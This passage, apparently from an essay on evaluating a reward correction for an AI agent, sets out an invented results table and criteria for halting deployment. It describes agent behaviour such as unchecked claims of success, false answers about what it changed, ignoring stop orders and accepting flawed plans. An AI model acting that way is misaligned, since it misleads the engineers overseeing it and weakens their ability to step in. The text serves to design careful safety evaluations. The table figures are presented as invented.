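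When engineers judge whether they could have prevented the damage, they should see the final state of both databases but not know which agent produced the record. The company should keep the full distribution of each measure as well as its average, and report each situation separately. It should also choose tests that resemble the agent's work, since other tests can miss the damage, as MMLU did.

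The results might look like this invented set, with 400 test jobs per agent:

| Measure | Original reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | 85% | 86% |
| Messages per job | 60 | 5 |
| Jobs in which the engineer could have prevented the damage | 41% | 33% |
| Jobs with an unchecked claim of success | 6% | 22% |
| Flawed plans that the agent accepted without objecting | 30% | 31% |

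The first two rows would look like a success in a progress report. The next two show harmful substitution: the agent has replaced chatter with false assurance, and its user is less able to step in. The 95% interval for the fall from 41% to 33% runs from about 1 to 15 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance if the jobs are independent. The last row shows no sign that the agent has become more agreeable.

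### Results that should stop deployment

The company should set its limits before it sees any results, and a fall in the number of messages should never make up for exceeding one of them. Reasonable grounds for stopping would be:

- The agent ignores a stop order or gives a false answer about what it changed, even once, if engineers confirm that the test itself was sound.
- The tests can't rule out a fall of more than five percentage points in timely warnings about serious problems.
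- Unchecked claims of success, or any other harmful feature on the list, become more common by more than the agreed margin.
- The correction helps one starting policy and harms another, and nobody can explain why.

The limit on timely warnings requires the company to show that the correction hasn't reduced them too much. A test that finds "no significant fall" doesn't show this, because it might be too small to detect one. If both agents' true rate of timely warnings in such jobs is 95%, the company would need about 300 jobs per agent to have an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point fall. Rare failures are harder to rule out. Even if the agent obeyed 300 out of 300 stop orders, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%.

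These limits compare the corrected agent with its predecessor, which never mentioned the 312 accounts. The corrected agent could meet them all and still miss most silent problems, so the company also needs a minimum standard for deployment, such as raising at least nine in ten of the problems that engineers rated as serious. Side effects don't always have to block a release. If the agent gives timely warnings more often but its messages become slightly more formal, the company could reasonably release it.

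If the agent fails because it claims success without checking, penalising its confident tone would be another correction to a single feature, and could push the agent towards vague reports or back towards sixty messages. After each correction, the company would have to repeat all the measurements, including those the agent had already passed. It would also need some new test jobs each time, because repeatedly choosing corrections to pass the same jobs would gradually turn them into another fixed test set.
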